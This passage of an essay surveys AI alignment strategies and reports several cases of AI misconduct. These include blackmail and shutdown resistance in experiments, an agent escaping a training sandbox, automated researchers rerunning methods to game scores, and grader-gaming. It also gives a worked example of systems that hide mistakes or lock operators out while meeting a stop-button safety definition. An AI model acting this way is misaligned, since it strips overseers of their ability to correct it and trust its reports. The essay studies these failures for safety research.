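Developers could also write the algorithms of intelligence themselves, instead of using gradient descent to train networks that nobody understands, as Johannes Mayer proposes in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. They would even write the algorithm that builds the system's model of the world. Only that model would ever change, which Mayer expects would make the system easier to reason about. Developers would then give the system one narrow task that could make the world safer, such as uploading a human mind.

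A critic put a dilemma to him. If programmers have to write in facts such as "tires are black", they will never finish. If the program learns such facts for itself, it will end up with millions of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36", and its goals would have to refer to entries that nobody understood. The critic added that present AI already has this structure, since people wrote the learning rule but can't read what the AI has learned.

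Mayer replied that someone who understood the learning algorithm well enough could control what it learns. The algorithm might work out the smallest set of concepts needed for a task and use only those, so that a system designing solar cells would have no concept of manipulating people. The critic doubted this, because an algorithm that can discover cars by watching a street will discover people in the same way. Manipulating people is also useful to a system that designs solar cells, because people can give it money for more experiments. Mayer's proposal is more attractive as a way to learn about intelligence than as a way to make a system safe, since he hasn't shown which properties of a world model would rule out dangerous plans.

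A related programme, guaranteed safe AI, does not require people to understand the AI itself. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed that developers supply a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier to check a proof that the AI's actions will stay safe in that model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed such work with £59 million.

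Suppose an AI controls a drug pump. The model states that a patient's body removes half of the drug every hour, and the safety rule is that the level must never exceed 10 units. If the pump gives at most 5 units an hour and the level starts at 10 or below, then the highest it can reach after the next dose is

½ × 10 + 5 = 10

The same is true an hour later, so the level never exceeds 10. This holds whatever goes on inside the AI, even if its goal is to poison the patient. But if a patient's bad kidneys remove only a fifth of the drug each hour, the same doses can bring the level close to 25. Mayer's critic makes the general objection that a proof about a model doesn't cover the real world.

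Engineers handle that problem with measurements and safety margins, which can work well for a pump. The problem is much harder to handle for an AI that negotiates contracts, because nobody has a reliable model of how people react to what they read, or a precise definition of manipulation. AI systems can now find difficult proofs, so the verifier may be easier to build than the model or the definition.

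These approaches would make AI somewhat less capable. The limit of 5 units would stop the AI from giving 8 to a patient who urgently needed them. Designing intelligence by hand could reduce capability far more, because Rich Sutton's examples from chess and speech suggest that hand-built systems lose to trained ones as computing gets cheaper. That might matter less for Mayer's system, which would have only one narrow task.

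The critic instead fears what would happen if Mayer succeeded. Mayer's system would probably need much less computing power than a trained network, perhaps so little that many groups could run it and governments could not control them. Mayer agrees that anyone who discovers how to build such a system before knowing how to steer it should keep the code secret, and ideally not run it at all.

### Stop until the science exists

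In Kosoy's view, a sane civilisation would wait for the theory, and some people want ours to do the same. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares suggests a rallying cry of "stop entirely" rather than a pause to give alignment research more time. He doubts that people can do that research safely even during a pause. As a backup, he would make AI a science again, provided that something prevents the new science from causing a catastrophe before anyone can direct what it produces.

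The most common reply is that people have to build advanced systems to understand them. Soares and Yudkowsky respond to this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it made somewhat more sense in 2015, when there was little to study. Since then, Microsoft's Bing chatbot has threatened users, and other models have resorted to blackmail in experiments or resisted being shut down. Nobody knows exactly why. Soares and Yudkowsky think existing models could keep researchers busy for decades, so any executive who built AI purely to make alignment research possible has succeeded and can stop.

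That is a strong answer to the claim that existing models have nothing left to teach us, but a weaker one to the claim that new problems appear only as systems become more capable. Mentioning a benchmark in the prompt changed Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than Fable 5.1's, and a late snapshot of o3 depended much more than an early one on what it inferred its grader would reward. Researchers who had stopped at the earlier models would have had less chance to study either effect. But this supports stopping at each new level of capability until people understand it, not racing through several levels at once.

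Soares and Yudkowsky think the whole approach of training networks is a dead end for alignment, though they don't think an aligned superintelligence is impossible in principle. They also don't want to go back to the hand-written AI of the 1980s, so a halt would have to last until someone found a new approach, and they can't say how long that would take.

A long halt would require countries to cooperate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is not many years ahead of China. If the theory took eight years and the lead were one year, a country that slowed down alone would use up its lead seven years before the theory was ready. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious,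 then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. They disagree about premise 2 as well as about China, and someone who thinks careful engineering is enough has much less reason to wait.

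### Let capability rise only with safeguards

AI companies have begun to propose a middle course between halting AI development and racing ahead. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

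They don't think alignment alone would be enough. They warn that, even if people align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than premise 2, since it makes understanding necessary even after alignment succeeds.

In September, after one of its agents broke out of a training sandbox, OpenAI by its own account temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But OpenAI's Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In the commentary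 *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) describes this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which comes directly from the loss of a model that has finished pre-training:

perplexity = e^loss

Jakub Pachocki proposed that each company commit to limits on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower number means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

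Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to this one, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes. The first is that pre-training loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

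Kaplan's next objection is that companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing the training so that the measured loss gets worse but the finished model does not. He also fears that a limit on pre-training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

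Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at prediction, with an average uncertainty of one bit per character. If one has tokens of four characters and the other has tokens of five, their perplexities are 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁵ = 32. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a shared sample of text that none of them had trained on.

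Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The other measures are closer to what people worry about, but someone still has to set a limit for each. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit on loss is therefore a guess about where danger begins, and a better guess would need some of the missing theory.

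A limit can help even if people don't know exactly where the danger is. The post by Altman and Brockman bases the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which they can partly test without a theory of intelligence. That threshold may be close, since the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. But showing that safeguards are sufficient is harder than showing that monitoring has failed. If premise 2 is right, companies may reach a threshold and have no evidence that justifies going past it, which would turn the agreement into a halt.

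Companies that profit from the race may not be the right ones to run this process. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. Amodei's second essay does ask for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles, which include outside audits, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Outside evaluators would answer part of Karpf's objection, because a company would no longer be the only judge of its own safeguards.

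### Upload a human mind

Soares would prefer to reach a good future by another route, such as uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. Altair also considers uploading the best long-term hope. He would use limited AI as a tool to help people upload and improve their own minds, and doesn't see a path to success in which an AI works out human values and then maximises them.

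Uploading appeals to people who accept premise 2 because one can copy a thing without understanding it. Someone who accurately copies a book in a language they can't read will still preserve its meaning. Similarly, a faithful copy of a kind person should be kind, even if nobody has a theory of kindness. But the copyist has to know which marks are letters and which are stains, and researchers would have to know which details of a brain matter.

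Uploading a human brain is an enormous task. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry that affects how neurons respond. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and decades later they still couldn't predict its behaviour from the wiring alone. More encouragingly, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring that correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. It seems very likely that advanced AI will come before a human upload unless somebody stops or greatly slows AI development.

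One reader of Soares's essay thought his position was inconsistent. The reader argued that if people can't trust a complex system they can't analyse piece by piece, they shouldn't trust an upload or a greatly enhanced human either, since nobody can analyse a brain that way. On this view, anyone afraid of machines smarter than people should also be afraid of people with an IQ of 300 and ordinary human drives.

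Another reader's comment suggests an answer. People have lived under the power of other people for all of history, so they know that most humans care about one another, even though they don't know why. Nobody has comparable experience with AI. This is an advantage for uploading, but history also includes many people whom power made worse. An upload would also be in a position no human has been in. It could copy or alter itself, and if it ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain, it would live through a year in less than nine hours. Soares accepts that uploading is dangerous but thinks its dangers are easier to overcome.

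Uploading might not avoid the alignment problem, because Mayer and Altair would both use AI to make it possible. Somebody would first have to build an AI capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

### Does understanding AI also make it stronger?

Soares raises a difficulty for almost every option that involves research. He expects that if people could see how a trained network works, they would find a mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks. They would have to untangle it to make the system pursue a chosen goal, but this would also make the system more capable, because the tangle makes it slow and error-prone. Soares thinks the gains in capability would come first, because stupid behavior is easier to notice than a wrong goal. If so, every advance in alignment would let somebody else build a stronger system, and alignment would never catch up.

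A participant in the discussion of Mayer's proposal went further and argued that anyone with a robust alignment method could easily turn it into a recipe for general intelligence. To keep a learning system aligned, people have to know how it will change as it learns. If they know that an efficient intelligent system changes only in certain ways, they know something about how to build one.

Mayer answered that people could learn some parts of the solution without learning much about the rest. In Mayer's example, knowing how to design an agent that neither resists a stop button nor tries to press it would help people build capable AI much less than knowing how to learn a good model of the video game Minecraft. The other participant agreed. Elliott Thornley's proposal to train agents with no preference between early and late shutdown is another such part, because it concerns an agent's preferences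 and doesn't help it achieve anything. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader, the model even earned less reward.

So Soares's claim holds for some alignment research but not all of it. It is most convincing for general theories of how a mind learns and plans, which premise 2 seems to call for, and least convincing for work on goals and shutdown. Manheim counts mathematical work among the safety research least likely to speed up AI. But a sympathetic reader of his argument reported coming close to ideas that could make AI more capable, and keeping several of them private for over a year as a result. The reader also asked how anyone could tell in advance whether a theorem about the limits of planning would help someone else write a better planner.

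The harm such research does depends on how fast the rest of the industry is moving. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 discoveries away and the industry makes 20 a year. If alignment researchers accidentally add one more a year, dangerous AI arrives about 17 days sooner. Learning how to direct AI may be worth that lost time. But if a treaty has halted the industry, only the alignment researchers' discoveries bring dangerous AI closer. Their research could therefore be the main danger during a halt, which is why Soares wants a way around the problem and not just more time to work on it.

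## Can AI systems work out the missing theory?

Plans for finding a theory of intelligence in time mostly assume that people will do the work. In 2026 AI systems began to settle mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so perhaps AI could find the theory instead. But developers would then rely on systems whose goals they can't yet verify.

### What AI has proved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics. One proves the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that even a good approximate answer is hard to find for many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems people gave it.

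In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

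Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps, or 8,000 steps for a 20 × 20 table. The best known methods for the permanent take at least about 2^n steps, or more than a million for the same table.

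In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that this difference is unavoidable. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that any method for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a constant. Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n), so the bound eventually overtakes it, however large k is. If c were 1, the bound would overtake n³ once log n passed 27, for tables with more than 134 million rows.

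These results matter for alignment because agent foundations research produces mostly definitions and theorems. If researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Altair can state a conjecture precisely, an AI system might now prove or disprove it far sooner than they could.

A refutation could be just as useful. Kosoy's plan A, which she compares to cryptography, may rest on unproved assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted an assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says this lowered his confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. An alignment guarantee that depended on the refuted hypothesis would have been worthless, and the refutation could have warned its users before an accident happened.

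A checked proof doesn't always bring understanding. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the unique games conjecture for many years, found the central construction in OpenAI's proof bizarre. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described her reaction the next day, when apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by any human. That may be acceptable if people want only a guarantee, but it is a serious drawback if they want a theory to reduce their confusion about how reasoning works.

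### What a proof checker does not check

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, as *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* warns mathematicians.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the usual symbol for the natural numbers includes zero. Someone who forgets this will write a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, but nobody will be able to prove it.

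Sometimes the code proves less than readers expect. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For instance, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Mathematicians have some protection against bad definitions. In October the company Axiom Math produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure what the theorem means, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena does not report that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false.

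A bad definition of safety can instead make the theorem easier to prove. Suppose developers define a system as safe if it halts within a second whenever its operator presses the stop button. They write a program that checks the button before every action and halts if someone has pressed it. The proof takes a few lines, and Lean accepts it. Now suppose three systems contain this program, and each runs 1,000 times. In 100 of its runs, each system makes a harmful mistake that would lead a well-informed operator to stop it.

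| System | Operator presses the button | System halts | Harm continues | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its mistakes | 100 times | 100 times | 0 runs | Yes |
| Hides most of its mistakes | 2 times | 2 times | 98 runs | Yes |
| Locks the operator out of the room | Never | Never | 100 runs | Yes |

The theorem is true of all three systems. The third never has to halt, because the operator never reaches the button.

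The developers could add a rule that the system must not change the chance that someone presses the button. But good work also changes that chance. If people would stop an idle cleaning robot in 5% of runs and a hard-working one in 1%, only the idle robot obeys the rule. A better rule might forbid only changes that come from deception or force, but the developers would then have to define deception and force. Each repair depends on a judgement about what people mean by safety, and the developers can't use Lean to make that judgement.

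AI could help by searching for systems like the second and third. People often find it easier to recognise a bad example than to write a good definition, and they can see that a system is unsafe if it locks its operator out, without having to trust an AI. But a search that found nothing would not show that the definition was right.

Liehr and colleagues describe a game in which a language model translates a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle error, and people try to spot which translation is wrong. The players can compare both translations with an exact theorem in ordinary mathematics, but a formal definition of "safe" couldn't be checked this way, because nobody has an exact statement of what the word means.

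### AI that does alignment experiments

Much alignment research consists of experiments, where AI's results are easier to judge. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, describes AI agents that tried to correct ten faults of language models. The faults included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

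For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks per fault. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

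(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. A geometric mean combined the results, so little progress on any one benchmark lowers the overall score sharply. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.54 but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01)^(1/3), or 0.19.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

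The contest was not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the one with the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high by chance. The unseen benchmark is better evidence because the agents could not tune their methods to it.

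The methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten main runs. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating.

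In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So AI can already do much of the work of aligning a stronger model, at least as measured by the audit.

Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks because success was measurable, the work otherwise took a lot of human time, and they thought it safer to automate research in which an objective score decides whether a fix works. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent also has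 no score to improve when a fault has no benchmark, as with the accounting system's unwanted goal.

### Work that nobody can score

The tasks that matter most for premise 2 are harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one may be such a task.

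Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, a research agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

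Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start out even, and ten studies each triple the odds that it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 3^10 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002%. But if all ten rely on the same account of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this account is wrong and makes the studies uninformative, the probability of scheming is at least 5%, about 3,000 times as high.

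Other sciences correct such mistakes over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment, people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Research by humans carries that risk too, but AI would produce far more work for people to check, and its errors might be harder to spot.

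### Is formalisation now the bottleneck?

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), the alignment researcher David Africa argued that AI would soon do nearly all well-specified technical work. The main constraint was now turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. For example, researchers who study a model's "persona" must choose whether to define it as a state the model tends to return to, a hidden variable or a cluster in its internal activity. Africa thought AI could suggest 20 such definitions but could not judge which one captured the worry. He expected AI to roughly double the speed of this work, with no sudden jump within 18 months.

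That month, someone asked online how useful AI was for agent foundations. A researcher in the field replied that models worked best as an improved search engine for finding known facts relevant to a problem. The researcher said they could occasionally combine such facts into a technically dense proof, but were almost always useless for anything new. The researcher later said that newer models were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and that it was too early to tell about original theory.

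Both assessments are already partly out of date, and forecasts about what AI can't do in this field have a poor record. Africa expected automation of well-specified mathematics to lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI released its 372 solutions. The unique games proof relied on a new kind of code, so AI can clearly produce original technical ideas. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs by itself within five years.

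Africa's claim about formalisation has held up better so far, though his 18-month period doesn't end until September 2027. Khot, Valiant and Riemann had already stated the questions that AI answered. AI invented new definitions in the process, but these only had to make a proof work, whereas a definition of honesty also has to match what people mean by the word.

Chen and colleagues' results are some evidence against Africa's other claim, that AI lacks the judgement to choose research directions. Their AI agents did as well with directions they chose themselves as with directions from experienced researchers. But these agents could try an idea and see its score in half an hour, while someone who chooses the wrong definition of an agent may not find out for years.

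### Experiments first, concepts later

Joe Carlsmith proposed a way around this bottleneck in an April 2025 essay. People could first build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use it to help work out how to align superintelligence. He thinks this first step should be easier than working out how to align superintelligence without AI help.

He divides research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people interpret experiments and run new ones to test their interpretations. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. He counts theories of agency and intelligence as conceptual, along with much of philosophy, where experts often disagree for centuries.

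Carlsmith would automate experimental work first, because people have a good record of judging experiments. Large numbers of automated researchers could then improve the tools for judging conceptual work. For instance, they could test whether a debate between two AI systems helps people reach correct answers, study how honesty in one kind of task carries over to another, or look inside a model for signs of deception. With better tools, people could rely more on AI's conceptual research.

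People need the ideas for building an AI system safely before they build it, so that system can't supply them. Carlsmith says that any such help would have to come from somewhere else "on pain of circularity". He is cautiously optimistic that the first AI systems that can do research at an expert level will not require major conceptual advances. If premise 2 is already true of those systems, his plan fails at the first step.

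### Trusting the answer

The circularity objection is that people can't trust an AI's theory of alignment unless they already trust the AI. Suppose an AI gives its developers a theory of how networks acquire goals, and the theory implies that the AI is aligned. An aligned AI might produce that theory honestly, but a misaligned one might produce a false theory with the same implication.

The objection doesn't apply to answers that people can check. If an AI reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, whatever the AI's goals are. People can also rely on a machine-checked proof, as long as they understand the statement it proves, and they can repeat an experiment. The objection is much stronger against a definition of safety or an overall judgement that a model is safe, the kinds of work that Africa and Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

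People may also struggle to check work that they could check in principle. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 automated AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about a hundred million words a day, so they would depend on other AI systems to summarise the rest. Those systems would have to be reliable and aligned, and Lermen points out that producing such systems is itself a goal of alignment research. The study by Chen and colleagues already depends on AI systems to some extent, because Claude models proposed the fixes, inspected the code for cheating and judged the open-ended audits.

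Developers might instead train AI on tasks that people can check and rely on its good work carrying over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this requires a way to predict how training generalises. Learning mechanics is meant to help predict this, so developers may need part of the missing theory before they can trust AI to find the rest.

### Which research speeds up more?

Even trustworthy AI systems doing research could leave people worse off if they speed up capability research more than alignment research. Lermen expects them to do so because capability is easier to score. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the best published result rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment is harder to score because properties such as not deceiving people are hard to define, and a model that can tell it is being tested can fake them.

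Suppose that, at human speed, alignment would take another 8 years of research and dangerous AI another 10, so alignment would be ready two years early. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast but alignment research only four times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after one year and alignment after two. Alignment research would have to speed up at least eightfold to be ready in time.

Carlsmith's partial answer is that capability research also involves work that is hard to judge, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the same problem. Companies will probably automate capability research whether or not anyone automates alignment research, and if they do, leaving alignment research to humans would put it further behind. But he accepts that the solution may come too late, and he still thinks it is extremely important to restrain capability while alignment research catches up.
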